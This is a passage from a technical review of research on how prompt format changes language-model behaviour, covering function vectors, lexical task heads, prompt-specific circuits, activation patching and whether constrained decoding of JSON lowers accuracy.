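If "dirty" has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled examples and 0.25 after the replacement, the effect is 0.15. The researchers ranked the heads by their average effect over all tasks and kept a small set $H$ of the best, which was ten heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

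$$v_t = \sum_{h \in H} \bar{a}_h^t$$

Each test added a function vector to the hidden state at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
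| GPT-J 6B | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues also tried the vectors from GPT-J on 20 other templates with different prefixes and separators. On prompts without examples, the vectors raised accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. The vectors therefore work outside the template they came from, but their effect varies a good deal.

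In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors worked mainly when the researchers took them from the colon before an answer, and hardly at all when they took them from other tokens. If a model gathers information about the task at a separator, changing the separator could disrupt that process, although this experiment doesn't test that. The same researchers couldn't get function vectors to work on prompts without examples in Gemma 3, so the method may not suit every model.

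### Instructions against worked examples

Davidson and colleagues adapted the method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text unrelated to the task: tokens sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They then measured how much each head's average output restored the right answer. Over about 50 simple tasks, the resulting instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

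The 20 heads with the largest effects for instructions and the 20 with the largest effects for examples had seven heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average, so four is far above chance. But in both models, most of the heads on each list are missing from the other.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the two lists come from different tests. Heads make the list for examples if they help the model recover from wrong pairs, and the list for instructions if they help it recover from irrelevant text. Single heads also had smaller effects for instructions, which suggests that more heads contribute. If so, the top 20 heads account for less of the total effect, and small differences in effect determine which heads are included.

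The researchers also built mismatched vectors by taking the heads found with instructions and using their outputs on worked examples, and vice versa. Both kinds worked less well than the matched vectors, but in most tests the drop was smaller when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples. Vectors made from unrelated heads did no better than adding no vector, so the choice of heads matters.

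Adding the instruction vector and the example vector together usually raised accuracy more than adding either alone, as one would expect if the two carried different information. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from the larger size of the combined vector. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the two formats may share a representation of the task that their method can't find.

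### Shared heads with different content

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, searched for a representation common to several formats, including multiple choice. They used seven relations between words, such as opposites and plurals, in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and English multiple choice. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

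Each head's score came from comparing its outputs for every pair of the 1,050 prompts. The score was high if the outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation and different for prompts with different relations, whatever the format. The sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs is called a "concept vector". These heads were almost entirely different from the heads with the largest causal effects. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 50 heads by score and the top 50 by causal effect had one head in common.

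Function vectors depended heavily on the format. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts had a cosine close to zero. Within one type of format, Llama 3.1 70B's function vectors had an average cosine of 0.90, whatever the relation.

In one example, the prompt mixed pairs of opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model gave 49% probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added a vector for opposites taken from each format. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

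| Vector added | From open-ended English | From open-ended French | From multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet", +56 | "su" and "dou", which begin French words for sweet, +31 and +27 | An opening bracket, +53 |
| Concept vector | "sweet", +49 | "sweet", +54 | "sweet", +35 |

Multiple-choice answers in these prompts begin with a bracket, and the function vector from multiple choice made the model produce one. That vector encoded the next step in its own format, while the concept vector encoded the relation.

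Opiełka and colleagues also patched head outputs from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts. The largest effects still came from the function-vector heads. The two formats therefore seem to use some of the same heads to carry different content, so counting shared heads isn't enough to determine whether two formats share a mechanism. The experiment doesn't compare prompts that succeed with prompts that fail, so it can't show whether the difference in content reduces accuracy.

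### Lexical task heads

Yang and colleagues chose heads by applying the logit lens to every head's output and looking for words that name the task. After "The capital city of Japan is", the output of a head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decodes to "cities" and "towns". The same head's output decodes to "cities" when the prompt is just "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", and to "companies" when the task is to name the maker of a product. They call these lexical task heads.

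A head qualifies for a single prompt if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on a handwritten list of words for the task. The list for product makers, for example, includes "company", "firm" and "institution". A head qualifies for a prompting style if it qualifies on at least 10% of the prompts. The researchers separately identified retrieval heads, whose outputs decode to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

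The study covers 13 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 17 simple tasks, including opposites, plurals, translation, capitals and currencies. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On prompts that this model answered correctly, instructions and worked examples for the same task shared an average of 73% of their lexical task heads. Unrelated tasks often had different heads. This result is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' result because the two studies count different kinds of heads, and lexical task heads hardly overlap with the 20 most important function-vector heads in the same model.

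Yang and colleagues tested whether the shared heads do the same job in both styles. They averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, multiplied the averages by a constant, and inserted them into a prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't say what to do. Outputs taken from instructions and from examples had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have the same effect.

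The study then uses these heads to explain why some prompts fail. In the base version of the model, accuracy on opposites differed by a factor of four between prompts. Yang and colleagues propose that a failing prompt activates the task heads too weakly to direct the retrieval heads, and they offer several kinds of evidence:

- Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and those heads had larger outputs.
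- In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number or strength of active task heads as the prompt included more examples.
- Replacing the heads' outputs in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones repaired some of the failures.
- As the scaling increased, more retrieval heads decoded to the right answer.

When the signal for a task is weak, the model may follow another association. Asked who makes the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, it may name the film instead of Dodge. A prompt can also suggest a competing task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from, so that example fits either task. Prompts with this example activated the "company" heads less and the "country" heads more than prompts with a clear example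 such as "Gmail: Google".

### How strong the evidence for weak activation is

The lenient thresholds probably don't explain the 73% overlap. If the decoded tokens were random, a list of 20 words would match one of the top ten on about 0.2% of prompts, given a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens. A head that decodes to "city" after "Korea: Seoul; Japan:" can't be copying the word from the prompt, as it might be after an instruction that contains it. The results also don't depend heavily on the choice of words, since the researchers found comparable sets of heads when GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.2 Beta wrote the lists.

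The repairs are harder to interpret. The researchers selected prompts that had failed, so accuracy started at zero and could only rise. Suppose a model assigns nearly equal probability to two answers, one of them correct, on each of 200 questions and gets 100 right. A disturbance that makes it choose between the two at random would repair about 50 of the 100 failures. It would also break about 50 of the 100 correct answers, but an experiment restricted to failures would not record those new errors.

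The experiment with a related task partly answers this objection. It used the same heads but had less effect, so the content of the patch matters. But the study reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads, which would show whether intervening on the lexical task heads has a special effect. Averaging also doesn't remove all information about the answers. The task about musicians has only four possible instruments, and some of the heads decode to "guitar" or "piano". A patch that only raised the probability of the four instruments could repair some failures without conveying what the task was.

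If weak activation causes the failures, restoring the heads to their activation level in successful prompts should fix them. A repair that needs several times that level is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the heads can force an answer. In the paper's programming examples, activating the "Python" heads with a scaling factor of 1 left the model writing JavaScript, a factor of 6 made it switch to Python, and a factor of 10 made it repeat the word "Python".

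The correlation with the number of examples is also weak evidence by itself, since extra examples could raise accuracy and strengthen the task heads independently.

The result of the second test of competing tasks depends heavily on which task the researchers counted as correct. The model saw lists of two numbers and had to choose the even one. It was 94% accurate with the examples "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4", but 0% accurate with "[2, 5] → 2" and "[4, 3] → 4". Choosing the first number fits the second set of examples just as well, so a model that answers 1 for "[1, 6]" has made no mistake. The heads labelled as representing "even" decoded to "pair", "two" and "duo", which could equally refer to the two numbers in every list.

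All 17 tasks have short descriptions, such as "opposite" or "currency". The choice between a colon and a line break has no such description, and neither do many tasks people give language models. Yang and colleagues describe their account as partial, and the range from 10% to 90% supports this. The range is also the most direct evidence so far that prompts for the same task can differ in how strongly they activate shared heads.

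### Different circuits within one task

A model's internal route to an answer can change even when prompts differ only in wording or word order, a much smaller difference than that between instructions and worked examples. Researchers usually study a circuit only within the prompt format they used to find it, as *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead traced a separate circuit for every prompt. The task was to complete sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and the prompt ends with "John gave the bottle to", so the right next word is "Mary". The prompts combined two orders of the names with 15 wordings.

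Their method starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the right name. For each attention head among them, it splits the vectors at the two token positions involved into contributions from earlier components. It then removes the most influential contributions until the head's attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend where it did, and the method repeats the procedure on the attention heads that produced them. This takes one run of the model and no patching.

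In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups according to the order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small groups according to the wording. One important head in GPT-2 small took part in both groups, but the signals it received in each were very different, with a negative cosine similarity. When the name to be returned came second, four earlier heads marked that name as the second item in a pair. When the name came first, the important head depended on more general cues about sentence structure.

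In an earlier version, *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) made the stronger claim that no tested model has a single circuit for the task. The current version puts more weight on components that prompts share. The descriptions of the signals are tentative, because a language model wrote them and another check found only 63% of GPT-2's signals and 31% of Gemma-2 2B's to be interpretable. The method also doesn't trace what caused the MLPs' outputs. The researchers traced only prompts that the models answered correctly, so using a different circuit does not in itself cause errors.

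Other work on small models also found that templates matter. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studied how GPT-2 small matches verbs to their subjects, and found that the circuits fell into two groups, depending on the template, with almost no overlap between the groups. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. It used 32 versions of four tasks, and some versions changed the difficulty as well as the surface form. Circuits carried over in fewer than half of the pairs of versions.

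That study also shows how little an overlap figure can reveal. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number found in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other version, and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. For circuits of equal size, these values mean that 62% and 70% of the connections were shared, a difference of eight percentage points.

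### Rewording a sentence as a question

A change of format can also alter the balance between two known mechanisms. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) replicates an earlier study. The prompts state something false and then ask the model to complete the same sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either copy "Google" or recall "Apple".

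GPT-2 small recalled the fact in 5.0% of cases. When a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" replaced the repeated sentence, the model recalled the fact in 49.8% of cases. The two figures come from overlapping but not identical sets of facts, which can hardly explain such a large gap. Copying is easy when the prompt repeats a sentence word for word, and the question removes that repetition. The logit of the false answer also fell by about 20% in GPT-2 small, which fits this explanation. It fell by less than 10% in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

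The researchers then multiplied attention to the false word by five in two GPT-2 heads that suppress copying. Factual answers rose to 46% with the repeated sentence and to 94% with the question. The 94% excludes more than 1,300 prompts on which the model now gave neither the factual nor the false answer. With those included, factual answers made up 64% of all 4,329 prompts.

Changing the format had about the same effect as intervening on the heads, and the two effects were partly additive. But the result may not extend to newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found no small group of heads with comparable influence, and their interventions raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

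### The 9.8 and 9.11 case

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) reports repairing an error that depended on prompt format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11. It wrongly chose 9.11 when the question was placed between "Q:" and "A:", and usually did so when the prompt used the model's chat template. It answered correctly when the question was followed by "Answer:".

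Sandoval copied activations from the run that ended in "Answer:" into the "Q:" run. Copying a whole layer produced gibberish, but copying only the output of the attention heads in layer 10 produced the right answer. Copying the same output in layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying from the failing run into the working one produced the error. Further tests suggested that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads were enough, that seven were too few, and that odd-numbered heads never worked. At least 60% of the attention pattern had to be replaced.

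Sandoval interprets the sharp thresholds as evidence of distinct modes of computation, but greedy decoding would produce a sharp threshold even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly. Suppose the right answer trails by 3 logits without the patch and leads by 2 with the full patch. If the gap changes evenly, the right answer takes the lead at 60% of the patch.

The division into even and odd heads is also surprising, because the numbering is largely arbitrary. Llama's heads form groups of four that share keys and values, and renumbering the heads within a group doesn't change what the model computes. A real division by number would be a remarkable coincidence, so an error in the code that selects the heads is a more likely explanation until someone rules it out.

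The reported numbers also contain several inconsistencies:

- The 1,000 trials per format used a temperature of 0, at which the model should give the same reply every time. They amount to one observation, and can't support the narrow confidence interval in the paper. An error rate of 95% for the chat template is also hard to explain at this setting.
- A table of other models gives rates such as 95% and 25% from ten runs each, which is impossible.
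- The paper states both that all 32 heads are necessary and that eight are enough. A figure caption credits single even heads with perfect success, while the text reports that one head never works.
- The appendix prints the "Q:" prompt as the one that always succeeds.

The repair has little support beyond the original pair of numbers. Of the five pairs tested, three caused no error in either format. The model failed on the other two, and the patch repaired 9.8 against 9.11 but not 10.9 against 10.11. Sandoval counts this as success on four of five pairs, but three of those four needed no repair. No independent replication seems to have been published.

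Even if the repair is real, the patch may carry the answer across instead of correcting the comparison. Both runs contained the same question, and the patched activations came from the run in which the model went on to answer 9.8. The logit lens showed the runs diverging only at layer 25, so layer 10 probably didn't hold a finished answer. It could still have held something simpler, such as a preference for the number mentioned first.

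Patching in activations from a different question would distinguish these possibilities. The model correctly chose 7.9 over 7.85 in both formats, and in that question the larger number comes second. If activations from that question made the model answer 9.8, they would be transferring a way of comparing numbers, whereas an answer of 9.11 would mean they were transferring a preference for the second number. Patching in both directions, as Sandoval did, can't distinguish the two, because either kind of information would fix the error in one direction and cause it in the other.

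### What a successful patch proves

A successful patch shows that the inserted activation is enough to change the answer, given everything the researcher left unchanged, but the original error may have come from somewhere else. Similarly, a driver can correct a car that pulls to the left by turning the steering wheel, even if the cause is a flat tyre.

Components other than the patched ones may also work. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected function-vector heads in GPT-J with a new method based on how far a head's output on a task departs from its average behaviour. For language tasks, only two of its ten heads were among the ten chosen by causal effect. Yet when both vectors were plain sums of head outputs, the vector from the new set scored 0.40 and the other scored 0.27. Therefore, even if two studies report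 different heads for two formats, the model may work the same way in both.

Shared components can also be misleading evidence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, were largely the same across examples of a task. But removing one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit did. Heads shared by two formats may therefore be ones that almost every task depends on. Circuits made of single neurons, by contrast, were specific to a task but changed from example to example. Whether two formats seem to use the same machinery thus depends partly on the size of the parts compared. Comparing heads tends to suggest shared machinery even when the tasks are unrelated, while comparing neurons tends to suggest different machinery even for two questions in the same format.

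## Experiments on structured output: the prompt or the decoder

A developer who wants JSON instead of prose asks for it in the prompt, and may also use software that prevents the model from writing anything else. Both the request and the enforcement can change the model's answer. Researchers can switch them on separately to test which one lowers accuracy, without comparing attention heads or neurons.

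### How constrained decoding works

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. For JSON, developers usually add a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each can hold. Before every token, constrained decoding works out which tokens could continue the text validly, gives all others a probability of zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{masked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \in V_t]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in V_t} p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

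$V_t$ is the set of permitted tokens, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for others, and $Z_t$ is the total probability the model assigns to permitted tokens. Removing the tokens that aren't permitted is called masking. Suppose a model would begin its reply about the largest planet with "The" 92% of the time and with an opening brace 8% of the time. If the grammar permits only the brace, $Z_t$ is 0.08 and masking raises the brace's probability to 100%. Inside the answer field, almost any text is valid, so $Z_t$ is close to 1 and masking changes little.

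### The first reports of a loss

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-3-8B, under increasingly strict format requirements. In the mildest condition, the model answered in prose and a second step converted the reply. In the next, the prompt asked for JSON, XML or YAML. The strictest condition used JSON mode, which the researchers assumed works by masking. Accuracy on reasoning tasks mostly fell as the requirements became stricter. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as prose and sometimes better.

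On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse in JSON mode because its replies always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before it had reasoned. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. A program couldn't parse 60% of its JSON replies on that benchmark, which probably explains the drop.

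The study also tested GPT-4o-mini with a newer setting that enforces a full schema. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Task | Prose | JSON requested | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Last letters | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

On all three tasks, enforcing the schema gave slightly higher accuracy than only asking for JSON. The differences are no larger than the usual variation between prompts, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that enforcement causes most of the accuracy loss from structured output.

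### Separating the request from its enforcement

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested the effects of the prompt and the decoder separately. (This is not the Lee whose team compared letter scoring with answer-text scoring.) They compared three conditions: free text, a prompt that requests a format, and the same prompt with masking. The difference between the first two is the effect of requesting a format, and the difference between the last two is the effect of enforcing it.

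They ran six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. A correct answer counted even if the reply broke the format.

The researchers tested six models on three benchmarks in four formats, each with and without masking, which gave 144 comparisons with free text. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose result changed and checks whether significantly more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Accuracy was significantly worse in 72 comparisons and significantly better in 4. Chance alone would produce three or four significant improvements. Of the 72 losses, 40 were in mathematics, 26 in logic puzzles and 6 in science, where the smaller number of questions makes a loss harder to detect.

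To find the source of the losses, Lee and colleagues used a prompt that contained both the grammar and worked examples. They found a significant effect of the request, masking or both in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format. In 36 of the 39, the request had lowered accuracy before masking was applied. Masking had a significant effect in 15 and was the sole cause in only 3. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and masking lowered it by a further 1.6.

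Masking looks less important in the counts than in the averages because an effect of 1.6 points is often too small to reach significance with a few hundred questions. Masking accounts for nearly 30% of the average loss, and for a larger share with JSON in mathematics, where the six models lost an average of 6.6 points without masking and 11.0 with it.

Requesting a format can also make writing worse. When Qwen3-8B had to write in LaTeX, an LLM judge scored its texts 13.7 points lower. The loss was still 10.1 points after the researchers removed the markup, so most of it came from the writing itself.

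### Closed models and their exceptions

The same study tested four small, cheap commercial models. The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with free text, in percentage points.

| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

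The three newer models lost no accuracy on average from the request. Most of the gains came from logic puzzles, where a template with a field for reasoning seems to have made GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast work through the clues more reliably. GPT-5-nano, the oldest of the four, lost accuracy much as the open models did.

In the study, GPT-5.4-nano shows the clearest harm from enforcement. Masking hardly affected it with JSON. With XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59.4 points under masking, compared with 2.7 points when the prompt only asked for XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. On an identical prompt, GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%, so the grammar can't be the only cause. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model to produce JSON under a mask and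 that the skill did not carry over to other formats.

### Shorter replies

Lee and colleagues propose that asking for a format makes a model reason worse because it changes how much the model writes. Across about 110,000 pairs of replies, 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free-text ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. When a model had answered a question correctly in free text, its structured answer was least likely to be wrong if the two replies were about the same length. If the structured reply was much shorter or much longer, more than 40% of these answers were wrong. The pattern was nearly the same with and without masking, which fits the view that it comes from the request for a format.

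Question difficulty could also produce this pattern. Hard questions tend to get long replies that vary in length, and their answers tend to vary between runs, so large differences in length and changed answers would occur together even if neither caused the other.

Many of the changes in answers may also be random. Without masking, 24.1% of the answers that were correct in free text became wrong. Free-text accuracy was 61.5%, so these changes alone would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points, but it fell by only 4. Changes from wrong to right must have offset the other 11. The researchers drew one sample per question at a temperature of 1, so two free-text runs would also have disagreed on many questions. Comparing such runs would show how many of the changes the format causes.

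Experiments that control when the reasoning stops provide better evidence. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lets a model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, then applies the mask. When the trigger came too early and cut the reasoning short, accuracy fell by more than 30% on grade-school mathematics but only slightly on classification. A format can also lengthen the reasoning. With one version of the prompt, Nemotron 3 Nano answered logic puzzles in a median of 160 tokens in free text and over 2,000 in XML, and XML raised its accuracy by 20.5 points. With the same version, however, XML lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 44.9 points.

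If the format interferes with reasoning, letting the model reason first should restore accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that it usually did. Having the model answer in free text and then reformat the answer in a second call significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before giving its structured reply raised accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11.

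Some of these gains are larger than the accuracy lost to formatting. On the science questions, the reformatted answers of Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3.1 32B were 7 and 8 points more accurate than free text. Copying an answer into JSON can't correct it, so either the second call changed or completed some answers, or the scoring program missed correct answers in the free text. In the second case, formatting lowers accuracy by more than reported.

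### Probability on permitted tokens

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, reach the opposite conclusion and blame the mask. Their argument centres on $Z_t$, which they call the feasible mass. The smaller it is, the more masking changes the model's distribution. They measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at each step equals:

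$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{masked}} \,\|\, p) = \log \frac{1}{Z_t}$$

The divergence is 0.11 when the permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when their total probability is 0.01. For a whole reply, it is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Reddy and colleagues argue that repeated changes of this kind push the model towards text that is easy to keep valid but leads to a wrong answer.

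Their example is to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for $x$. With masking, the model returned 27. When it first wrote an unrestricted draft, it returned the correct answer, 14. The wrong answer, 27, is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step, and the schema had no field for reasoning. An unmasked model that had to answer at once could have made the same mistake, so the example doesn't separate the effect of masking from the effect of skipping the working.

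The main experiment better separates the effects of the prompt and the decoder. It tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on MATH-500. Average accuracy was 51.8% with a plain prompt, 48.7% when the prompt described a JSON schema, and 29.0% when masking was added to the schema prompt. Describing the schema therefore lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, close to the 3.9 in the other study, but masking lowered it by a further 19.7 points, compared with 1.6 in the other study.

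As further evidence that $Z_t$ matters, the paper reports a correlation of 0.71 across drafts between the sum of $\log Z_t$ and whether the final answer was correct. Easy problems could raise both the sum and accuracy, since a model that is sure of its answer may also be surer of the next token.

They also predicted that a tighter schema would do more harm. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics reportedly fell from 81.6% to 63.0% when the answer had to be an integer instead of a string. However, the paper's main results list 73.2% for this model with the looser schema and 81.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. If the larger model's figure was copied by mistake, the drop was about 10 points instead of 19.

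### The proof that masking cannot hurt

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (October 2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking can't lower accuracy when the prompt, the expected format and the preceding reasoning are held fixed and the grammar permits the correct answer.

Let the correct answer $y^*$ consist of $T$ tokens. Its probability without masking is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Masking never removes any of these tokens, because the answer is permitted, and it divides each probability by $Z_t$:

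$$P_{\text{masked}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t} \geq P(y^*)$$

Every $Z_t$ is at most 1, so their product is too, and the probability of the correct answer cannot fall. It rises whenever the mask removes a token with nonzero probability at any step of that answer.

The formula applies to random sampling, but masking does not lose correct answers under greedy decoding either. If the unmasked model would have written the correct answer in the right format, the mask permits its most probable token at every step, and that token is still the most probable after masking. The argument also covers a whole reply, including its reasoning, as long as a reply in the wrong format never counts as correct.

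Under that strict condition, Nguyen and colleagues count a correct JSON object as a failure if the model wraps it in code-block marks, because their mask would forbid those marks. They argue that a developer who finds the marks acceptable should write a schema that allows them. This choice greatly affects their results. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on grade-school mathematics when they only asked for JSON and 86.7% when they enforced it with the mask, but only 0.2% of its replies without the mask were readable.

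Their tests on open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters also show that masking has little effect when a model already follows the format. On the last-letters task, they let Llama 3 8B reason in free text and finish with a JSON answer. Enforcing the JSON left its accuracy at 53.6%. A mask that also required exactly four letters raised accuracy to 71.0%, partly by restoring letters that the model had dropped when copying its answer. Unlike a pure format constraint, this mask supplies information about the answer.

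The clearest sign of harm from the prompt comes from SmolLM3-3B on a version of the task with eight names. When the model was asked to put its reasoning and answer into JSON, with no mask applied, 97.6% of its replies were readable but none were correct. When it reasoned in free text and added JSON at the end, it scored 14.4%.

### How both accounts can be right

Masking can raise accuracy and still distort the model's choices. Suppose the grammar permits only two first tokens, a and b, and each has probability 0.1 under the model. The remaining 0.8 goes to words that begin a free-text reply. After a, the model always produces valid output with the right answer. After b, it produces valid output 10% of the time, always with a wrong answer, and otherwise breaks the format.

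Without masking, the model gives a correct and valid reply 10% of the time. With masking, a and b each have a probability of 50%. A reply that begins with b can no longer break the format, so it ends in the wrong answer, and accuracy is 50%. The mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid reply but doesn't account for how likely the model is to complete one.

Another method would be to sample whole replies from the unmasked model and discard the invalid ones. Valid replies starting with a have a probability of 0.1 and those starting with b have 0.01, so 0.1/0.11, or 91%, of the remaining replies would be correct. Masking produces a smaller share of correct replies because it divides each reply's probability by the product of its $Z_t$, which differs between the two. The product is 0.2 for a, which raises its probability fivefold, and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for b, which raises its probability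 fiftyfold.

A low $Z_t$ alone therefore doesn't favour a wrong answer. If every valid reply must start with the same unlikely brace, masking raises all their probabilities by the same factor at that step. The distortion arises when $Z_t$ differs between right and wrong replies. Reddy and colleagues make this point in their derivation, but their measure of total divergence doesn't distinguish the two cases.

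The score also depends on whether free-text answers count. Suppose the free-text replies are right three quarters of the time, and replies that begin with b and break the format are always wrong.

| Method | Correct and in the format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 10% | 70% |
| Masking | 50% | 50% |
| Sampling from valid replies only | 91% | 91% |

Masking adds 40 points by the first score and removes 20 by the second. The proof applies only to the first.

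Reddy and colleagues' results show the same reversal. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500. The third column comes from a separate comparison in their paper, which counted only correct answers in valid JSON.

| Model | JSON requested, any format counts | JSON requested, only valid JSON counts | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
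| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

Masking looks very harmful when compared with the first column of scores but almost neutral when compared with the second. The unmasked models often gave the right answer in a reply that wasn't valid JSON. Masking prevented such replies without making the models much better at solving problems in JSON. The 19.7-point loss therefore comes largely from forcing models to follow a format instruction that they otherwise wouldn't have followed.

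Different scoring rules can't explain the whole disagreement, since Lee and colleagues also accepted answers in any format. Their models broke the format in 44% of unmasked replies. Part of the difference may come from how each study recognised a correct answer. When Lee and colleagues replaced their answer-checking program with an LLM judge, the average loss in mathematics shrank from 10.1 to 6.6 points, because the program had missed correct answers inside markup. The two studies also tested different models.

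Training can narrow the gap between masking and sampling from valid replies, which is a separate problem. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a grammar. This improved greedy decoding under a mask by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, but the tasks did not include the mathematics problems discussed here.

### Results that depend on the model

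*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the idea that the choice of model matters. In its tests, asking for JSON changed accuracy by less than 6 points in either direction. Masking lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, a noisy 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen3-8B result is close to that of Lee and colleagues, who found that masking added about 2 points to the same model's loss. The large losses occurred in Llama-3.1-8B, an older model that Reddy and colleagues also used.

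On tasks that need little reasoning, masking can help even very small models. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as copying receipt details into JSON. Masking made every output valid. It also raised Llama-3.2-1B's content score from 0.77 to between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on which of two masking libraries was used. Without masking, some models wrote a price as text, "4.98", where the schema required a number. Masking eliminated this error.

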